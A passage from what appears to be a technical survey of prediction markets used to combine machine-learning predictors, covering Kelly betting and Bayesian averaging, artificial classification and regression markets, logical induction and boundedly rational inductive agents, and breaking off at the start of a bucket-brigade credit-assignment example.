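Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that every component bets this way and treats the price as given, ignoring its own effect on it. The market clears when the components buy equal numbers of rain and dry contracts, because each pair pays out exactly the dollar that the two buyers put in. A component with wealth share $w_i$ and a belief $p_i$ above the price buys $w_i(p_i-m)/(m(1-m))$ rain contracts. One with a belief below the price buys $w_i(m-p_i)/(m(1-m))$ dry contracts. The two totals match when $\sum_i w_i(p_i-m)=0$. Since the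 shares sum to one, this means

$$m=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

The clearing price is the wealth-weighted average belief. Adding up stakes and winnings also gives a simple formula for each component's new wealth:

$$w_i' = w_i\,\frac{p_i}{m}\ \text{ if it rains},\qquad w_i' = w_i\,\frac{1-p_i}{1-m}\ \text{ if it stays dry}$$

For the three rain forecasters with equal wealth, the price is 0.57, and a rainy day has this effect:

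| Component | Belief | Share before | Stake | Share after rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.26 on rain | 0.53 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.03 on rain | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.22 on dry | 0.12 |

If all three repeat their reports the next day, the price is 0.53 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.71.

Bayes' rule gives the same new shares. If each share is treated as the probability that the component's model is the correct one, Bayes' rule multiplies it by the chance that the model gave to what happened, then divides by the average chance across all models. That average is the market price, so a Kelly market performs *Bayesian model averaging*, the standard method of weighting models by their posterior probabilities.

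### The regret bound

Let $L$ be the market's total logarithmic loss and $L_i$ that of component $i$. Applying the wealth formula round after round turns the initial share $w_i$ into $w_i\,e^{L-L_i}$. No component can own more than all the money, so this quantity is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$L-L_i\le \ln\frac{1}{w_i}$$

This holds for every component and every sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary chooses the sequence. If the day after the rain is dry, the market's total loss is 0.57 + 1.24 = 1.81 and B's is 1.43, so the market's regret against B is 0.38, below the limit of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. B's share of the wealth has risen to 0.49.

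The bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds. For 1,000 components with equal wealth, it is 6.9 after a hundred rounds or a million. Hedge's general bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Yet Hedge with logarithmic loss and a learning rate of 1 has exactly the same weights as the market, because $e^{-L_i}$ is the product of the probabilities that component $i$ gave to the outcomes. The bounds differ because the general analysis measures Hedge's loss as the average of the experts' losses, which is 0.74 on the rainy day, while the market's loss is that of the average forecast, which is 0.57. Bayesian averaging gives the same guarantee without a market.

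The guarantee also requires every component to bet by the Kelly rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a Kelly bettor may take money from a better forecaster that bets some other way, making the price less accurate. When the components are code, a designer can impose the rule.

### The best bettor and the best mixture

In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 Kelly bettors with random fixed beliefs bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price closely tracked the event's observed frequency. After 15 rounds, in which the event occurred 10 times, the distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the posterior obtained by updating a uniform prior on those rounds. Because each bettor's belief was fixed, all the learning came from money moving toward bettors whose beliefs were close to the observed frequency.

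This worked because the 100 beliefs covered the whole range. Suppose instead that only A, B and C bet, and that it rains on half of all days. B has the lowest logarithmic loss, so it eventually owns nearly all the wealth and the price settles near 0.6. A suitable mixture of A, B and C would forecast 0.5 and do better, but Bayes' rule is designed to identify the one correct model, not the best mixture.

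In *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012) change the betting schedule to find the mixture. Each component splits its wealth equally among all the training cases, bets on them at the same time, and takes its total return as its new wealth. For one rainy and one dry day, this gives A, B and C shares of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, whereas betting on the days in sequence gives 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33. Repeating the procedure on the same two days moves the price toward 0.5. Each repetition is one step of a standard algorithm for fitting the weights of a mixture model, so here too the market reproduces an existing method.

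### Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake

Many gamblers bet only a fraction $\lambda$ of the amount given by the Kelly formula, a practice called *fractional Kelly*. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI betting agents, reports that the professional bettor Bill Benter did this to reduce the effect of errors in his estimates. The full formula assumes the bettor's probability is correct, and *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) notes that it can make individual bets far too large when bettors misjudge their edge.

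C has this problem in the half-rainy climate. At a price of 0.6, C is right to bet against rain, but its belief of 0.2 is so extreme that it stakes two thirds of its wealth every day. As a result, its wealth shrinks by about 18% per day in the long run. If C staked a fifth as much, with the same forecasts and price, its wealth would grow by about 2% per day. If all three components bet small enough fractions of their wealth, none takes over, and the price fluctuates around 0.5.

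Beygelzimer and colleagues show that fractional Kelly is the same as full Kelly with a revised belief, $\lambda p+(1-\lambda)m$. The bettor moves its own probability part of the way toward the price. The clearing price becomes

$$m=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i w_i}$$

If C bets half its Kelly stake while A and B bet in full, the first day's price is 0.64 instead of 0.57. A weaker regret bound still holds because the logarithm is concave. If component $i$ starts with a share $w_i$ of the wealth and bets a fraction $\lambda_i$ of its Kelly stake, the market's loss exceeds the component's by at most $\ln(1/w_i)/\lambda_i$. For 100 components with equal wealth that each bet a fifth of their Kelly stake, the bound is 23, compared with 4.6 if they bet in full.

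When Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation with $\lambda=0.2$, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price never settled. The price tracked a weighted observed frequency, with each round's weight shrinking by about 4% per round. Discounting old data would help if the underlying probability drifted, but here it was constant, so the discounting only added noise.

A component can also learn its own fraction by treating itself and the market price as two experts. If it starts with equal weight on each, the regret bound ensures it never loses more than half its wealth. Deferring to the price is often wise. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite a forecasting contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of all entries beat 99.7% of participants.

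### Forecasts that change before the outcome

So far, each component has made one forecast per outcome. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, extends the price formula to components that revise their forecasts while earlier bets are still open. Let $b_i$ be a component's cash, and let $s_i$ be what it will receive if the event happens, or a negative number if it will have to pay. Then

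$$m=\frac{\sum_i b_i p_i}{1-\sum_i s_i p_i}$$

With no open bets, this is again the wealth-weighted average.

In Beuoy's example, two forecasters give the home team's chance of winning a basketball game before each quarter. Alice reports 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. Bob starts at 80% and then gives Alice's forecasts one quarter late, at 50%, 50% and 80%. The home team wins, and both forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.145. But if each starts with $50 and they bet against each other using the Kelly rule, Bob ends with $40.55, because he repeatedly takes a position that he later abandons.

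After the first quarter, Bob's position is already worth only 45 dollars, so the market can shift weight between components before any outcome is known. In Beuoy's simulations, the betting contest generally outperformed average Brier scores and logarithmic losses at telling a correct model from an incorrect one. But a component can also earn money by being early to a consensus that turns out to be wrong. Bob and Alice agree by the last quarter, which closes all their bets, so Alice would have made the same profit if the home team had lost.

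### Other utilities and other prices

Kelly betting is one of many possible betting rules. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) gives each component a *utility function*, which assigns a value to every level of wealth, and each component buys whatever maximizes its expected utility. Different utility functions lead to different rules for combining the same beliefs.

With logarithmic utility, the components are Kelly bettors and the price is the mean of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. With exponential utility, $-e^{-W}$ for wealth $W$, the price is the geometric mean of the beliefs, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Bettors with exponential utility make the same bets whatever their wealth, so the market cannot learn by moving money between them.

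With linear utility, a component stakes all its wealth on whichever contract is cheaper relative to the probability it assigns. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, a rain contract costs $m$ and a dry contract costs $1-m$, so the market clears when a share $m$ of all the wealth is bet on rain. This price is not generally the wealth-weighted median belief, although Storkey describes it that way. If A holds 0.53 of the wealth, B holds 0.35 and a third component holds 0.12, the weighted median is A's belief of 0.9, because A owns more than half. The clearing price is only 0.6. B is indifferent at that price and takes the other side of part of A's bet.

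Storkey, Millin and Geras study the *isoelastic* family, in which bets grow in proportion to wealth and a parameter $\gamma$ sets the aversion to risk. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives Kelly betting. If all components share the same $\gamma$, the price of outcome $k$ is

$$m_k=\Big[\sum_i V_i\,P_i(k)^{1/\gamma}\Big]^{\gamma}$$

where $P_i(k)$ is component $i$'s belief in outcome $k$. The weight $V_i$ depends on the component's wealth and on how well it agrees with the others, so a program has to find the price by iteration. Values of $\gamma$ above 1 favor outcomes on which the components agree. As $\gamma$ grows, the price approaches the wealth-weighted geometric mean. With equal wealth, the rain forecasters produce these prices:

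| Utility | Price of rain on day 1 |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic (Kelly) | 0.57 |
| Isoelastic, $\gamma=2$ | 0.58 |
| Exponential | 0.60 |
| Linear | 0.60 |

Storkey, Millin and Geras tested these markets on seven standard classification datasets. They trained a random forest of 20 trees and turned each tree into a bettor with a randomly drawn $\gamma$ above 1. On all seven datasets, the market assigned higher probability to the correct answers than the original forest did. A market of neural networks did better than the market of trees on three of them.

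The choice of utility function had more effect than training the wealth. On the printed-letter recognition dataset, where this was examined most closely, switching from logarithmic to isoelastic utility raised the score more than training the wealth did. Training the wealth matters most when some components are much worse than the rest, but trees from the same forest are about equally good.

### Barbu and Lay's classification market

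Barbu and Lay use betting functions in place of utilities. For an input $x$ and prices $m$, let $\phi_i^k(x,m)$ be the share of its budget that component $i$ bets on answer $k$. They test three versions, each built on a classifier that gives answer $k$ a probability $h_i^k(x)$:

- *constant* betting stakes a share proportional to $h_i^k(x)$, whatever the price;
- *linear* betting stakes $(1-m_k)\,h_i^k(x)$, so bets shrink as the price rises;
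- *aggressive* betting stakes $h_i^k(x)$ while the price is below the component's own probability, and nothing once the price is clearly above it.

The prices must satisfy

$$\sum_i \beta_i\,\phi_i^k(x,m)=m_k\sum_i\sum_j\beta_i\,\phi_i^j(x,m)$$

where $\beta_i$ is component $i$'s budget. In words, the price of each answer equals its share of all the money bet. After the correct answer $y$ arrives, each component loses what it staked and receives one unit of money for every contract it holds on $y$:

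$$\beta_i\leftarrow\beta_i-\beta_i\sum_k\phi_i^k(x,m)+\beta_i\,\frac{\phi_i^y(x,m)}{m_y}$$

Constant betting is equivalent to Kelly betting. A component that puts 90% of its wealth on rain and 10% on dry holds contracts on both sides that partly cancel, and its final wealth is the same as under the Kelly formula. If it spreads only a fraction $\lambda$ of its budget this way, it is a fractional Kelly bettor. Storkey objects that a constant bet is unrealistic because it ignores the price, but the equivalent Kelly bet adjusts to the price. Hu (2012), in *Combinatorial Modelling and Learning with Prediction Markets*, also prefers to start from utilities, since economists derive purchases from them.

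The objection is stronger against linear betting. If every component assigns rain a probability of 0.9, the price equation gives a price of only 0.75. A designer who chooses betting functions freely can end up with a market price that differs from every component's probability.

Barbu and Lay prove that constant betting with small steps, scaled by the total amount bet, is a form of gradient ascent on the likelihood of the training data. The budgets move toward the weights that maximize the probability the combined forecast assigns to the correct answers. The result is only approximate for betting functions that respond to the price. Statisticians fit mixture weights by maximizing the same likelihood without a market.

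The design's more distinctive feature is its *specialists*, which bet only on some inputs. Barbu and Lay illustrate this with points inside and outside a triangle. Each side of the triangle divides the plane in two, giving six half-planes, each with its own specialist. Three specialists cover the half-planes that don't contain the triangle, so they bet "outside" and are always right. The other three bet "inside" and are often wrong, so they end up with small budgets. When a point is outside the triangle, at least one rich specialist bets and outweighs the poor ones. Only the three poor specialists bet on points inside the triangle, and they are all correct. The market classified all 2,000 test points correctly.

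### What the experiments found

For their main test, Barbu and Lay trained random forests of 50 trees on 31 public datasets. Each leaf became a specialist that bets only on the inputs that reach it. The forest gives its trees equal weight, while the market learns a separate budget for each leaf. The constant and aggressive markets each had significantly lower error than the forest on 22 datasets, and the linear market on 19. None of the three markets was significantly worse than the forest on any dataset. The table shows error rates in percent for six of the datasets.

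| Dataset | Random forest | Constant | Linear | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 16.6 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 14.1 |
| Isolet (spoken letters) | 17.0 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| Car | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Satimage | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Letter recognition | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Balance scale | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

The gains were consistent but mostly small. The constant market lowered the error by at least one percentage point on only seven of the 31 datasets. It also did as well as the aggressive market, so the improvement came from giving different leaves different weights rather than from bets that react to the price.

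Barbu and Lay also compared the constant market with implicit online learning, another method for adjusting the weights one example at a time. The market did significantly better on nine datasets and lost on none. On 5,000 synthetic problems, the constant and aggressive markets estimated probabilities better than the forest when the two classes were fairly easy to separate. The linear market was better when the classes overlapped heavily. This is consistent with linear betting pulling prices toward one half, which is nearly the correct probability when the classes are almost indistinguishable.

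*The Artificial Regression Market* (Lay and Barbu, 2018) extends the design to numerical predictions. The market has a contract for every real number, and the prices form a probability density. Almost no bettor would hit the exact value, so one version also pays for near misses, with a payment that falls off along a bell curve around the true value. The other version pays each bettor according to the density it placed on the true value. With constant betting, the final prediction in both versions is an average of the bettors' predictions, weighted by their budgets.

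On 23 datasets, the exact version had significantly lower error than a random forest on 12 and higher error on three. For the bell-curve version, the counts were 11 and two. These results favor the market unfairly, because Lay and Barbu trained it for 50 passes over the data and reported the pass with the lowest test error, but made no such selection for the forest.

### Experts who report one after another

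These markets all take the components' bets at the same time. If the components report in sequence, a later one can copy an earlier one, and an attacker can wait to see what honest components have reported. To deal with this, *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets* (Kutty and Sami, 2011) combines budgets with a market scoring rule, under which a report that only repeats earlier information earns nothing.

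Every expert has a reputation $r$, which can be any number. Its influence is $e^r/(1+e^r)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and limits how far its report can move the forecast. Its budget is $\ln(1+e^r)$. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm computes the expert's gain per unit of influence, multiplies it by a constant of at most one eighth, subtracts a small correction, and adds the result to the expert's reputation. While an expert's influence is small, it grows by a roughly constant percentage with each equally good report, much as wealth compounds under Kelly betting.

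A lower starting reputation limits the damage an attacker can do, but it can also waste more useful information from honest experts. Kutty and Sami scale gains so that no report can help or harm the forecast by more than 1. With a constant of one eighth, an attacker that starts with $r=0$ can do at most 5.5 units of net damage over any number of rounds, and one that starts with $r=-5$ can do at most 0.05. But an honest expert must also earn its influence, and lowering the starting reputation from 0 to -5 raises the limit on the useful information the algorithm wastes in the meantime from 81 units to 173. Each new identity has its own budget, so the limit on total damage grows with the number of identities an attacker can create.

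The full regret bound compares the algorithm with one that knows from the start which experts are honest. It requires the true parameters of each outcome's distribution to become known afterward, which is rare in practice. It also depends on a condition about the variance of gains that Kutty and Sami expect to hold but do not prove in general.

### What betting adds to other ensemble methods

The experiments by Barbu and Lay and by Storkey are now mainly of historical interest. They compared markets with random forests, AdaBoost, implicit online learning, single decision trees and small neural networks, but not with gradient-boosted trees or *stacking*, which trains a second model to combine the components' outputs. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes some later designs, including an online regression market for disease surveillance by Jahedpari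 and colleagues, and a market by Nakshatri and colleagues in which each agent buys contracts only within a geometric region of the input space.

*Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) used a market to combine models trained on weather forecasts from three agencies, and tested it on 2025 data with some contributions missing. The combination was more accurate than any individual model. This supports combining different sources of information, but it doesn't show whether a market does so better than other methods, such as stacking.

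In the basic Kelly case, betting produces the same weights, forecast and guarantee as Bayesian averaging, and a few lines of code can compute them without any contracts. Beyond this case, betting is useful in practice because it lets predictors abstain or specialize and allows a wider choice of pooling rules.

When a component abstains, it keeps its wealth and the others set the price. If C has no information about tomorrow and makes no bet, the price is 0.75, the average of A's and B's beliefs, and C keeps its third of the money to bet when it knows more. The regret proof still applies to the rounds when a component bets, and on those rounds the market's loss exceeds the component's by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$. Online learning has had an equivalent method, known as "sleeping experts", since the 1990s. Other methods also allow components to specialize. *Ensemble Prediction via Covariate-dependent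 Stacking* (2024) lets the stacking weights vary with the input, and reports better accuracy than conventional model averaging on simulated and real data.

The correct pooling rule depends on how the components' information is related. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternative models applies, with each model weighted by its probability. If two components have independent evidence about the same event and started from the same 50% prior, the correct rule is to multiply their odds, so two reports of 0.8 should combine to 0.94. Markets of Kelly, exponential or isoelastic bettors all return 0.8 instead, because their prices cannot be more extreme than the most extreme belief.

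Storkey's 2011 design includes an exception called niche agents. Instead of a complete belief, a niche agent supplies a correction to the current price, and only for the variables it has information about. With exponential utility, the clearing price is a base forecast multiplied by all the corrections and then rescaled. If the base forecast is 0.5 and two niche agents each multiply the odds by four, the price is 0.94. A designer who knows that the components' evidence is independent can get the right answer this way, but multiplying the odds directly is simpler.

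## What can a market guarantee when the traders are all computable strategies?

The betting markets described so far admit only components that a designer has chosen, and most of them hold a full belief about whatever they bet on. A market can also admit every strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast, including strategies based on only one narrow fact. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proves that an algorithm can compute prices that none of these strategies can beat indefinitely.

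Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty about mathematics. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of "1 + 1 = 2". Probability theory thus assumes *logical omniscience*, the ability to see every consequence of what one already knows.

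### A market in mathematical sentences

The market has one contract for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and the contract is worth a dollar if the sentence is true. On day $n$ the market posts a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for each sentence $\phi$, and this price serves as the probability of $\phi$.

A *deductive process*, which is a program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences, gradually settles the contracts. For example, the list on day $n$ could contain all theorems of arithmetic whose proofs take at most $n$ characters. The day's plausible worlds are the many ways of labeling the sentences true or false that are still consistent with the list.

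A *trader* is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that turns the price history, including that day's prices, into purchases and sales. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day $n$ is bounded by a polynomial in $n$. It *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

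Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50, a trader buys one contract every day, and the proof appears on day 10. Before then, the trader is down at most $4.50 in any plausible world. From day 10 on, every contract is certain to be worth $1, and the trader's net worth rises by $0.50 a day forever, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If arithmetic proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but neither one separately, a trader can buy ten contracts on $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten on $\psi$ at 30 cents. Together they cost five dollars and are worth at least ten in every plausible world.

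Merely possible gains also count toward exploiting the market. Suppose the price of $\phi$ falls toward zero although the deductive process never refutes $\phi$. A trader can buy one contract for at most 50 cents, the next for at most 25 cents, and so on, halving the limit each time. It accumulates an unlimited number of contracts for no more than a dollar in total. Its net worth has no upper limit in the plausible worlds where $\phi$ is true, so a logical inductor's price for $\phi$ can approach zero only if $\phi$ is refutable.

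### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues works in four steps.

1. List the traders. The algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program fails to produce a valid strategy within its limit, it doesn't trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. Cap their budgets. For each trader, the algorithm makes one copy with a budget of 1 dollar, one with 2 dollars, and so on. It scales down each copy's trades so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world. Past profits raise the cap, so a successful trader can place larger trades.
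3. Combine them. The copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ receives a weight of $2^{-k-b}$, and trader $k$ joins on day $k$. The sum of all the weighted trades is one large trader, which can never lose more than 2 dollars.
4. Find prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whichever sentences are true. Over all days, its gains then total less than 1 dollar.

If some efficient trader could exploit these prices, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to trade without ever reaching the cap, and that copy's gains would be unbounded. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of those gains, minus at most 2 dollars in losses from the other copies, so its gains would also be unbounded. This contradicts step 4, which keeps the combined trader's gains below 1 dollar.

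The argument for step 4 uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1. If this rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only contracts that already cost a dollar and sells only contracts that already cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The algorithm searches through fractions by brute force until it finds prices close enough to these.

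### Why trades must be continuous

The fixed point may not exist if a trader's order can change discontinuously with the price. Let $\chi$ be the sentence "the price of $\chi$ today is below 50 cents", and consider a trader that buys one contract on $\chi$ when the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. At 49 cents $\chi$ is true, so the trader buys a contract worth a dollar, and at 50 cents $\chi$ is false, so it sells a worthless contract. It gains about 50 cents in either case, and it trades at every price.

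Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require purchases to vary continuously with prices. A trader may buy one contract at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and scale its trade smoothly in between, so that it does nothing at exactly 50 cents. In effect, traders can respond to prices with only finite precision. If a new sentence of this kind appears every day with a threshold of 80 cents, a logical inductor's prices for these sentences approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on.

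Setting prices against a single known trader is much easier. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) does this for an ordinary asset by lowering the price whenever the trader's program holds the asset and raising it whenever the program shorts it. If the price starts at 100 and moves 10% at each step, a trader that first holds one share and then shorts one loses 10 and then 9. But a different trader would profit from the same prices. The paper also proves a converse, that if a known program generates the prices and they change at every step, some computable trader profits at every step.

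Logical inductors have a similar weakness. Their prices are computable, so a trader with enough time could run the algorithm in advance, see whether each price will be above or below 80 cents, and bet accordingly. The guarantee holds only against traders that use less computation than the market.

### Why prices settle down

Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one contract at each low, sell it at the next high, and earn at least 20 cents per cycle without knowing anything about the sentence.

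The full proof changes the trader in two ways. First, its trades must be continuous, so it starts buying at 45 cents and finishes by 40, and starts selling at 55 cents and finishes by 60. Second, it must never hold more than one contract. Otherwise it might buy 10 contracts in one cycle, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after, and its possible losses would have no limit. With these changes, it can never be more than 45 cents down, and it earns at least 10 cents every cycle. If the price cycled forever, the trader would exploit the market, which contradicts the criterion, so the price of every sentence must converge.

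Other properties can be proved the same way, each with its own trader. In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches 1, even if the deductive process takes far longer to prove it. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they or earlier authors wanted from such a reasoner. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more followed.

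These results also show that a trader can improve the prices without making predictions, as every expert must in ordinary expert advice. For example, it can buy both a sentence and its negation when they cost less than a dollar together, without evaluating either one.

### Comparison with regret

Hedge's regret bound covers a list of experts fixed in advance and limits the regret after any number of rounds. The logical induction criterion covers infinitely many traders, including traders that react to the prices. But it guarantees almost nothing about any particular day, because a market that meets the criterion would still meet it if its prices were changed arbitrarily on finitely many days.

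The construction does limit each trader's gains. Since the combined trader gains less than 1 dollar and the other copies lose at most 2 dollars, the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ gains less than $3\cdot 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For trader 20 with a budget of 1 dollar, the limit is about 6.3 million dollars. If the trader that buys low and sells high were trader 20, the price could swing back and forth about 63 million times before the trader's gains reached this limit. Most useful traders would come much later in the list, since there are already about a million programs of 20 bits.

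No analysis could produce a general rate. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. An algorithm could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day on which the price violates the formula's bound. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the price converges to something below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no algorithm can decide provability in arithmetic, so no such formula exists.

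### Boundedly rational inductive agents

Logical inductors produce beliefs but do not make decisions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note that choosing the action with the highest expected reward under the inductor's probabilities fails, because the inductor may have poor beliefs about what would happen if the agent took an action it never takes. Their theory avoids such questions by using only the rewards the agent actually receives.

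In each round $t$, the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one, states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward $h_t$. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- It doesn't overestimate. The average of $e_t-r_t$ must be at most zero in the limit.
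- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation in some set of rounds $M$. Its record on those tests, $\sum_{t\in M}(r_t-h_t)$, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round, for example $1/(ni^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another test. The average total allowance paid per round still shrinks to zero.

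Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends an option that always pays 0.6, and promises 0.6. Hypothesis 2 recommends one that always pays 0.3, but promises 0.9. Both start with a wealth of 1. Hypothesis 2 wins these rounds among the first 205:

| Round | Winning bid of hypothesis 2 | Reward | Its wealth afterward, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
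| 19 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| 62 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 205 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

In all other rounds, the agent follows hypothesis 1 and earns 0.6. The gap between tests roughly triples each time, so the average loss per round from testing approaches zero. After 205 rounds, the agent has overestimated its reward by an average of about 0.01 per round. The record of hypothesis 2 is −3.6 and keeps falling, which justifies rejecting the hypothesis.

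The theory also handles a problem that an omniscient agent cannot solve. Option 0 gives a reward of 0.5. Option 1 gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses option 0, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would know its own choice, and would then want to choose differently. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take option 0. One hypothesis recommends option 0 and promises a reward of 0.5. Following it always yields that reward, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.5 from some point on, and to avoid overestimating, the agent must receive that much.

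A deterministic agent that behaves sensibly still has a regret of 0.5 per round, because after each choice of option 0, the reward from option 1 would have been 0.5 higher. Randomizing can remove the regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues object that low regret can then require a low reward. In one of their examples, the rewards depend on the probability $p$ with which the agent chooses the first of two options. The expected reward is $\tfrac14+\tfrac p2+\tfrac{p(1-p)}4$ and the regret is $p^2/4$. Always choosing the first option gives an expected reward of 0.75 and a regret of 0.25, while never choosing it eliminates the regret but lowers the expected reward to 0.25.

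The auction needs far less computation than logical induction. The agent needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Without this extra time, a hypothesis could run the agent's own program and promise a reward of 1 for an option that the agent was about to reject, so the agent would never test the hypothesis.

Two agents that satisfy the criterion can learn to cooperate when they play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, where regret minimizers learn to defect. But in any game, they can also come arbitrarily close to any other pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action, so the theory doesn't predict which pattern will emerge.

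### Doubts and practical uses

Philosophers have long used "Dutch books", sets of bets that guarantee a loss, to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. In the traditional version, a bookie who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can construct such a set. Logical induction weakens the standard by admitting only bookies with limited computing time and requiring only that their gains be finite. Its main result is that a computable reasoner can meet this standard, and that much of what people want from mathematical judgment follows from meeting it. It doesn't show that good reasoning requires a market, or that a market with a few dozen traders has any of these properties.

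One objection is that the theory is not informative enough about real reasoners. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory sets no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited resources can do, and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task requires. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", and their algorithm has no way to concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. Having prices and traders also doesn't make the algorithm easy to interpret. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

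The uses so far are mostly theoretical. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) presents logical induction as a way for one program to assign probabilities to another's actions before it has proved what they will be. Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether their theory could improve real systems.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) is the closest thing to an application, though it uses the idea of limited traders and not the algorithm. It treats a language model's probabilities as prices and measures the guaranteed profit a trader could make from a few related statements. If a model gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, a trader can sell both and gain 0.1 per unit staked. Checking small groups of statements is fast, but checking all statements together is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known.

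Dragonevskiy had planned to abandon the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model tested, and it was. In a later look at the data, the profits from asking the same question in two formats were larger, averaging 0.15 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.06 for one with 7 billion. Dragonevskiy then trained the smaller model with the trader's profit as a penalty. The median profit from negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.33 after ordinary training. But two of the four runs produced models that were consistent and useless, because they either gave every statement a probability of 0.5 or were confident regardless of the facts.

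Adding a Brier penalty on statements with known answers largely fixed this. Over ten runs, the profit from negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 after ordinary training, and the profit from changing the format was 0.04, compared with 0.12. Accuracy on facts was slightly higher. The penalty plays the same role as the deductive process in logical induction, where a trader can profit from a price that is consistent with all the others but wrong. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the method failed its planned checks on accuracy and stability. That model had seemed almost perfectly consistent before training, but it gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1, and traders that profit only from contradictions cannot penalize confident errors.

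## Can an auction decide which component acts and who gets the credit?

If several components forecast rain, each forecast can be scored against the outcome. But when components act in sequence, a single reward may arrive after the last step, and it doesn't show which earlier steps helped. Suppose a system answers questions about company accounts. One component finds the right filing, a second extracts the figures, and a third writes the answer. Only the answer gets a score, and dividing that score among the three components is the *credit assignment* problem.

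### The bucket brigade

In a bucket brigade, each winning bidder pays its bid to the component that acted before it. The first winner pays "the house", an account outside the population. For example, the finder might bid 4, the reader 6 and the writer 8, with a correct answer earning 10.

| Component | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
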